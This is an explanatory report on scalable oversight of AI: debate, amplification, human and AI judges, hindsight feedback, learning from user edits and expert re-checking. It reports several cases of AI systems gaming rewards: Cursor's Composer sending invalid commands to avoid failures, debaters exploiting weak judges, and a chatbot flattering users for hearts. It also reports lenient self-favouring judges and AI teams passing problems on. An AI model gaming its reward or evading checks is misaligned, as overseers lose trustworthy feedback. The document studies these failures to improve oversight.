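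Much more than $90 may depend on the engineer's verdict, however, because judging a summary during training shapes an assistant that may write thousands more. Leike and colleagues describe the user's feedback as "increasingly leveraged". This leverage gives her a reason to take care only if she recognises it and gets much of the benefit herself. A company that trains one set of assistants for a million customers will probably hire raters to judge the summaries, and those raters have no stake in her database.

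The assistants' own incentives can add to the problem. If each assistant is trained on the engineer's approval, training may favour a report that all records are safe over a report that several thousand are missing, unless she checks. An assistant trained this way behaves as though it had a stake in having its reports accepted, and the engineer then relies on it to judge the next assistant.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from one level to the next. A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Let the share of wrong verdicts at one level be the user's own error rate, b, plus m times the share at the level below:

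new error rate = b + m · previous error rate

Suppose b is 2%. If m is 0.5, because she catches many of her assistants' mistakes, the error rate never rises above 4%. If m is 1.5, because one faulty assistant misleads her about many outputs, the error rate rises over five levels from 2% to 5%, 9.5%, 16% and 26%. A stake could lower both b and m by making her check her own verdicts and question her assistants' reports. It could not help her find a problem that nobody thought to check for. Leike and colleagues point out that the assistants must cover every aspect of the result, because training can push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, an engineer who asks only about speed and formatting may never learn that customers are missing.

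They compare the arrangement to a company where managers judge their staff and are judged by other managers. Companies have the problem Alchian and Demsetz described, which is that every manager who monitors others needs a reason to do it well.

### Copying the person who asks the questions

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes *iterated amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. Copies of an AI model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers. The developer trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model can then help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

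The model gets no signal from outside this process about whether an answer is good. According to the paper, the goal is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines answers. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate her decisions and then makes most of them. If she usually accepts the first plausible answer to a subquestion, the second model will learn to do the same, and it will do so far more often than she could.

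Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, compared with tens of millions of examples to learn the tasks directly from correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm split the questions in place of a person, so the experiments show that the training can work but not whether people would split real problems carefully.

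Amplification demands more of the person than debate does. Irving and colleagues explain that a debate judge has to recognise a good objection, while a person in the basic form of amplification also has to think of the question that would expose a lie. Doing so takes effort as well as knowledge, and the method gives her no additional stake to motivate that effort. They suggest training a model to ask the questions instead, which would make the method more like debate.

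*Market making*, which Hubinger proposed in 2020, uses one model to forecast what a person will eventually conclude and another to find arguments that would change the forecast. The forecaster is rewarded for predicting the person's conclusion, even if she reaches it by skimming the arguments.

### Human judges in practice

Early experiments tested whether people could judge a debate about a text they could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters quoted evidence from a long story to a judge who could ask questions and make requests. Judges gave probabilities instead of naming a winner. This limits the damage from a confusing debate because a judge who learned nothing can say 50%, though doing so means admitting that she learned nothing.

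The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer and is right half the time. Judges did better with debate. In earlier studies, debates of only one or two turns on the same kind of question had not significantly helped judges. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while a more capable consultant made them less accurate. Persuasive skill seems to help a judge when someone equally skilled is arguing for the other side.

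Debate helped partly because the judge could not see the text. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. The debaters had been finding evidence for her, which is useful but different from helping her evaluate an argument. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers, who could search the web themselves, gained nothing from reading two opposing cases.

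Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hidden text. They recruited 507 people online, asked them about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or took part in another procedure, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words.

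Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, but the final accuracy was only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. With only about 100 people per condition, the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could also be chance.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Among people who read a debate, including those who later discussed it in a group, accuracy was 61.3%. It was 75% among the roughly one quarter who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate before their final verdict did not improve accuracy.

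Each participant judged a single short debate, which kept one debate from influencing the verdict on another but also gave participants no time to become bored. A rater who judges debates for a living would face the conditions that made Anthropic's testers approve more dangerous commands as a session went on.

### What happened when judges could earn a bonus

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that varied what judges believed they could gain. They asked each of 192 people four difficult two-choice questions about medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants guessed first, then questioned an AI model and answered again. The model was right about three of the four questions when asked directly.

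All participants could earn a £6 bonus on top of a fee of about £18, but the researchers told only a random half about it. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people moved towards the AI's answer.

This is weak evidence against stakes, because the bonus did not reward correct verdicts. A participant earned it if the same AI model was at least 10 percentage points more accurate on 72 similar questions when shown her conversations. She could not tell whether a particular question to the AI brought her closer to that goal. Nobody earned the bonus, although one participant with unusually long conversations missed it by less than a percentage point.

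Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they questioned the AI, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting its answer. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a simple form of debate. These arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but they did help when the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

A second experiment gave judges much more time and money. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to each judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. Participants saw each answer and its reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for participants with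 the list and 74% for those without it.

After doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants' research was still of some use, since they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

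*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, quotes participants' explanations. Many people became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. After one such search, a participant who was wrong wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

A search that finds no contradiction justifies a little more confidence. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time and never contradict a right one. After finding nothing, a person should raise her estimate to about 79%. Raising it to 95% would be a mistake, because it would assume that her search would have exposed almost any error. Experts judged that only 39% of the AI-written research questions about GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so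 many searches had little chance of exposing the error.

The second group of freelancers to take part, 39 people, earned $17.50 for every question they completed and could earn another $15 for each correct answer on 45 questions. The 67 people in the first group had no bonus for correct answers. Among those without the research list, average accuracy was 74% in both groups. With the list, it was 72% in the first group and 75% in the second. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random and changed other instructions at the same time, so these comparisons can't isolate the bonus's effect.

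Even this large bonus gave people only a modest reason to question the AI. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 75% of the time and expect to earn about $506 of the possible $675. If research raised her accuracy to 85%, she would earn about $68 more. At 20 minutes per question, that is an extra $4.50 an hour. When an AI is usually right, paying for correct verdicts mostly rewards people for agreeing with it.

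Ten other people answered the questions without AI help and were right 73% of the time. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers. The group without AI help was small and not randomly assigned. Still, seeing the answer first may have discouraged some capable people from working the problem out, even though they had a financial incentive to get it right.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which had found that people working with an AI did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the AI were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. That strategy works while people know things the AI does not, but it involves little checking and will help less as models improve. Harder questions may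 also have led to longer conversations, so this result does not show that questioning the AI did harm.

### When the judge is also an AI

Boredom and wages can't explain poor checking when the judge is an AI. Elasky and colleagues studied whether a weaker model could judge a stronger one's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. In each debate, a *proposer* wrote and defended an answer, and a *critic* agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw the proposer's defence but no critique.

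The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
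| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the mistake. With simpler instructions, the first pair's improvement fell to 7.3 points but remained significant. In the last two pairs, the improvement could be due to chance, and the judges checked less often after a critic gave its view, which they tended to summarise as testimony instead of testing.

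The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so Elasky and colleagues can't say whether a better critic would have been enough or whether the judges would have ignored it. They call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals added nothing. A busy judge could therefore read one objection instead of a whole debate. The result may not hold in training, where the prospect of a rebuttal could discourage a critic from making weak objections.

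None of these judges had anything to lose. An AI judge does not own a database or have to restore one. The closest it has to a stake is a training reward that makes correct verdicts more likely. Like a stake in accuracy, this reward requires ground truth. A badly chosen reward can also teach the wrong behavior, as when Agarwal and colleagues accidentally trained an auditor to stay silent. After training, the judge receives no reward for any particular verdict and has only the tendencies that earlier rewards produced, which may not suit a new kind of task.

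An AI judge can also behave as though it had a stake in the output being accepted. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models tend to favour their own outputs when they act as judges. A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another may therefore get a lenient judge even without rewarding it for approval.

Training debaters against such a judge can expose its weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues, one 2026 study found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Another found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback. The results are compatible, since debate might make a judge harder to fool but not impossible to fool.

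### Teams in which nobody feels responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examined why groups of AI agents can act less safely than one agent working alone. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams did less checking, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. The researchers conclude that one cause appears to be *diffusion of responsibility*, the psychological term for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead.

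The five engineers who shared a loss checked less because each bore only part of it. The AI agents had no loss to divide, so this can't directly explain their behaviour. They may have learned to check less from human writing, or from training tasks in which another part of the system did the checking. The judges that stopped checking when a critic appeared may have acted similarly.

Naming one agent as safety lead restored the safer behaviour, as did a shared document setting out the team's safety requirements. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Clearly assigning responsibility can apparently change how an AI agent behaves, even with no reward attached. The experiments used only Anthropic's Claude models, and other models may respond differently.

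The failure of mutual criticism is at most weak evidence against debate, because a debater is rewarded for winning the argument, whereas a teammate who is free to criticise can also stay quiet. But it suggests that adding more AI reviewers may achieve little if each can leave the problem to another.

Panels of AI judges can also suppress correct objections. Carro and colleagues had three copies of the same model discuss a debate and reach a consensus. The discussion made the panels' decisions less accurate. Judges who disagreed with the majority changed their verdicts 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Panels of seven that mixed different models became more accurate after discussion, though they did not have to agree. If all the judges make the same mistake, adding copies mainly makes a wrong verdict look better supported.

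### Can results replace the judge?

One argument about scalable oversight takes science as its model, because science has often found truths that nobody could verify at first. A scientific idea earns credit when it solves a practical problem or correctly predicts the result of an experiment, whatever experts thought of it beforehand. A developer could likewise reward an AI system for results. The engineer's script would earn its reward only if every customer appeared in the new table, however persuasively a debater defended it.

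On this view, debate is closer to peer review, because a model has a stake in convincing the judge, just as a scientist has a stake in convincing reviewers. Peer review works well in mathematics, where reviewers can check a proof. In other fields, researchers have learned to produce impressive findings that later experiments failed to reproduce.

Results explain only part of scientific progress, though. Mathematicians and philosophers can make progress without experiments. Much good work also comes from people who care about a problem, spend years on it and share what they find. Rewarding results gives people a reason to make discoveries but not necessarily to publish them, as companies with trade secrets show. An AI system trained only on results might likewise solve a problem without truthfully explaining how.

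For many tasks where people want scalable oversight, the results arrive too late to help train the model. Christiano and colleagues give the example of economic policy, which a person might judge by watching growth for several years. If a result takes five years and a developer releases a new model every six months, the feedback arrives ten models later. By then it is also hard to tell how much of the growth came from the policy.

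Markets can bring some of this feedback forward. An investor may pay for a good idea today because she expects it to succeed later, and she loses money if it fails. Market making borrows this approach, but it forecasts what a person will conclude, so its forecasts repeat that person's errors unless something else shows whether the person was right.

For other questions, nobody ever finds out whether the judge was right. Nobody will observe what would have happened if the engineer had rejected the new system, and no experiment settles whether a policy is fair. With a safety judgement, events may only be able to show that it was wrong. If a judge declares that a model would never deceive its users, years of good behaviour can't prove her right, and a serious deception may reveal her mistake too late for anyone to use that knowledge.

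One suggestion is to test a small share of claims and let the results affect the rewards for all the others. This resembles hiding golden questions among ordinary ones, and it could stop AI judges and debaters from settling on a shared mistake. It remains a hypothesis, and it would work only if the testable claims resemble the rest. A judge could be very accurate about database scripts, where anyone can check the result by counting the customers, and still be wrong about whether a model is safe to release.

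## How can a supervisor's stake be arranged to improve feedback?

An engineer usually rates an AI-written database script before she knows whether it works, and nobody asks her again after she finds out. The AI's developer can do little about the size of her stake, but it can change when she gives feedback, what counts as feedback, who else checks the output, and how often experts step in. Each change helps with some of the four conditions for good feedback: making the effort, noticing flaws, judging without bias, and reporting truthfully.

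### Asking later

Hindsight feedback mainly helps a supervisor see the flaw. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested it on chatbots that give advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Exposing people to real bad outcomes would be costly and ethically difficult, so the researchers simulated the outcomes. Training for the shopping task had four steps:

1. A language model plays a customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the features of the three televisions on offer, so the customer has to ask.
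2. The customer decides which television to buy, if any.
3. A *world model*, which is a language model that predicts consequences, tells the customer whether her purchase meets her need.
4. Knowing how each purchase turned out, the customer compares two such conversations and picks the better service. Training makes the chatbot behave more like the winner.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the customer rates the conversation by how well she expects the purchase to turn out. A chatbot can raise that rating by making her too optimistic. It can't improve the simulated outcome in the same way, because the developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

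Liang and colleagues scored an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. After training on immediate ratings, a chatbot built on the small model Llama-2-7b averaged −0.71, so at least 71% of its customers bought something unsuitable. Most of them still gave it five out of five. The same model trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.18. It still averaged 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model predicted the outcomes, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate.

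The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots built on a newer model, Llama-3-8B.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. They had no real stake, because the products were invented and the researchers told them what to look for, so information alone was enough to change their ratings. A real buyer of a television would get that information by using it, and her stake would give her a reason to notice and complain.

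Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution than how a quarrel between friends will end. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated, long-term consequences. Hindsight also doesn't guarantee honest feedback, since a manager who approved a faulty script to meet a deadline may defend it even after complaints arrive.

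How long a supervisor should wait before rating an answer depends on how quickly its consequences appear. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from rating early shrinks exponentially with the waiting time. If each week's consequences matter 10% less than those of the week before, a rating that covers the first 11 weeks can miss up to 31% of the possible difference between two answers, and one that covers 21 weeks can miss up to 11%.

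Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking real users who opt in about a conversation days or weeks later, for example whether they regretted a decision. Developers would use the answers to evaluate models at first, and to train them only after validating the measures. Anderson and colleagues accept that the answers may be sparse and biased, and that collecting them could encourage surveillance. To get more out of a few answers, they suggest training a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, but they have not tested any of these ideas.

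A user's next message provides hindsight more quickly. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model reassesses its earlier answer in light of the user's reply. If the user complains that she asked for only a yes or no, the model assigns a lower probability to the extra words in its answer, and training discourages them. This works only for problems that users mention. One participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, said that explaining why a response is wrong "is hard", and another seldom gave an AI feedback. The method could also teach a model to back down whenever a user objects to a correct answer.

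### Learning from what people keep

A programmer who deletes an AI's suggestion judges it without being asked. This takes her no extra effort, and she has little reason to misreport her judgement because keeping bad code would damage her own work. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) assume that edits are reasonably good feedback "since the user has a stake in solving their own problem".

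A developer can use an edited email, for example, to train a model in three ways. The model can learn to write the edited version, to prefer it to the original, or to produce drafts that need less editing. Learning to write the edited version can work badly if the user fixed only some of the problems, though that version may still be better than the original. One method trained several models, then switched between them according to how much editing each one needed. It did better than relying on a single kind of feedback, but the users in these tests were simulated. Measuring quality by the amount of editing also treats an unedited draft as perfect, even if the user never read it.

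Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on real users' behaviour. Its Tab model suggests code while a programmer types, and she presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. The model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

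0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only about two hours to release a new version and collect data for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This implies that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer bad ones to ignore.

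Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it automatically for new faults. In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

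Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model sent an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer therefore learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

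Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so every attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. This is plausible for failures that annoy users or change a metric that staff monitor. It is less convincing when a script seems to work but turns out a month later to have lost customers, because programmers would have kept the script and the model would already have earned its reward.

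Counting acceptances can also reward trivial suggestions. Under Cursor's simplified reward, a 20-line suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance earns 0.25 on average, while ten one-line suggestions with a 90% chance each earn 6.5 in total. Cursor's actual reward takes size into account. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began to count the accepted characters that programmers kept, and its new model raised this figure by 20%. An early version of that model had learned to pad its code with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary ones.

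A developer could wait longer and reward code that survives for months. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed about 649,000 lines of code that people and AI agents added to 215 open-source projects. When each contribution had equal weight, a line from an agent was 17% less likely than a line from a human to be modified at any given moment.

Such results depend heavily on how researchers measure survival. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, ran 88 analyses on code from the same dataset. When they compared code across projects and treated each line as independent evidence, code from Devin, an autonomous agent, was modified sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. This fell to three when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than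 human code. Developers with a stake in the project may have checked it well, but they may also have given Copilot easier work.

Whether a line of code survives is an ambiguous signal of its quality. It may last because it is correct or because nobody has looked at it, and a programmer may change it to fix a fault or to add a feature.

### Experts who re-check a random sample

Users learn what happened after they acted on an answer, while experts can spot flaws that users would never notice. A developer could use both by asking users to report outcomes and paying experts to re-check a random sample of answers. If the experts gain nothing from either verdict, this helps to catch flaws and reduce bias. The sample must include answers that nobody complained about, because re-checking only complaints would reveal false alarms but not the flaws users missed.

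Suppose experts re-check 200 answers and find flaws in 20, of which users had flagged five. Users therefore caught 25% of the flawed answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%. The sample is just large enough to suggest that users miss more than half of flawed answers, but too small to give a precise estimate of the share they catch.

The precision depends on how many flawed answers the experts find. To estimate a share p to within a margin w on either side, they need roughly

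1.96² · p(1 − p) / w²

flawed answers. If p is 25%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 72 flawed answers. Since one answer in ten is flawed, the experts must re-check about 720. A margin of 5 points requires 288 flawed answers, or about 2,880 re-checks. At 20 minutes each, this would take 240 hours for the wider margin and 960 for the narrower one. If only 1% of answers were flawed, it would take ten times as long.

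The developer probably can't rely on users to report outcomes unprompted. At Meta, users put a heart on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. If complaints were equally rare, a random sample of 200 answers would have about an 82% chance of containing none. The developer would have to contact the users in the sample and ask how things turned out. Being asked might make some users look harder for flaws, so the result would overstate how many flaws users report on their own.

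Re-checking can also discourage misreporting if the developer penalizes false reports. Suppose a manager gains $100 by approving a script he knows is faulty. If experts re-check 5% of approvals and spot 80% of the faults, he has a 4% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must exceed $2,500 to deter him. The experts also need a reason to be careful, so the developer could hide some golden questions among the answers they re-check.

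The evidence for this arrangement is mostly indirect. Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of their measurements, but a central fund had also started paying the auditors. Meta tested a different division of work between users and experts. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model to predict which messages would get a heart from users, and two others on expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

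In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version trained with a smaller weight on hearts and 28% more to the one with a larger weight. Helpfulness scores fell more with the larger weight, while safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. Too much training on hearts also led the model to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" The experts' scores exposed these problems, and Han and colleagues judged that the smaller weight struck a better balance. But the annotators didn't re-check the messages users had reacted to, so the experiment can't show how many flaws users missed.

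### Going back to experts during training

Experts rarely have time to grade every output in a training run, so a reward model usually grades them in the experts' place. But the longer training continues, the more the AI system exploits the reward model's mistakes. This leads to *over-optimisation*, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the experts would say that the outputs are getting worse.

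Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few expert judgements are enough. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model played the expert, critiquing and scoring each output it saw. A copy of the smaller model graded the rest as a proxy for the expert.

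In one version of the method, the researchers paused training every 50 steps and asked the expert to grade about 100 outputs. If the expert's scores had fallen significantly, they used fresh critiques to rewrite the proxy's grading instructions. In another version, they retrained the proxy on the expert's critiques at fixed intervals, without waiting for signs of over-optimisation. The table shows each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from using the expert throughout, and how many fewer expert gradings each method needed.

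| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rewriting the proxy's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retraining the proxy | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the instructions helped Qwen, but for Haiku it worked no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Retraining worked well for both, but only when it included critiques. When the researchers retrained a proxy on scores alone, over-optimisation set in within 200 steps of every update. A proxy trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. If the same holds for human experts, a developer should ask them to explain their verdicts, even if they judge fewer outputs as a result.

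In the tests of rewritten instructions, selecting which outputs to show the expert worked no better than picking them at random. Ye and Benton tried selecting outputs that the proxy graded inconsistently, and outputs on which it disagreed most with the expert. A developer can therefore show the expert a random sample and also use it to estimate how many flaws users miss.

Using experts sparingly lets them spend longer on each output, so they can put in more effort and are more likely to see the flaw. It doesn't correct an expert's own biases, which the proxy also learns. The experiment used an AI expert, which doesn't get tired or need hourly pay, so it doesn't show how people would perform. The lightest retraining method for Qwen still began with 3,000 expert gradings and added 1,500 at each update. At 20 minutes per grading, a person would need 1,000 hours for the first batch alone. Ye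 and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

### Comparing and combining the arrangements

| Arrangement | Main cost | Delay | Flaws it catches | Flaws it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking later | Contacting users, or building a simulation | Days to months; little if simulated | Those with consequences that users recognise | Harm that users never notice or never trace to the answer |
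| Learning from what people keep | Very little per judgement | Hours | Those that get in the user's way | Hidden flaws in work that people keep |
| Re-checking a random sample | Hundreds of hours of expert time | Days or weeks | Those that experts see and users don't | Rare flaws, and those that only the user could recognise |
| Going back to experts during training | Thousands of expert gradings | Repeated pauses in training | Those that the proxy has started to reward | The experts' own blind spots |

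The script that skips customers with no email address would pass some of these checks. The engineer would probably keep it, so a model that learned from her edits would be rewarded for the mistake. She would report the flaw a month later if customers had complained by then. An expert could find it sooner, but only if the script were in the sample and the expert realised that some genuine customers have no email address.

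Companies already combine some of these methods. Cursor uses automatic tests alongside its users' behaviour, and GitHub also asks specialists in particular programming languages to review Copilot's suggestions. Neither company reports how much each method contributes. Meta's experiment varied the weight given to users' reactions, so it gives better evidence of how users' and experts' judgements conflict.

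Researchers have tested other combinations only with AI in place of people. Liang and colleagues trained their chatbots on simulated customers, and people tried only the finished versions. Ye and Benton used a language model as the expert. Training on reports that real users give weeks later is still a proposal, as is having experts re-check a random sample of those reports.

A developer could also try using the same sample of answers both to ask users what happened and to collect expert critiques for retraining the proxy. Estimating users' blind spots to within 10 points takes 720 answers, which would supply about a quarter of the gradings that Ye and Benton's lightest retraining method started with.
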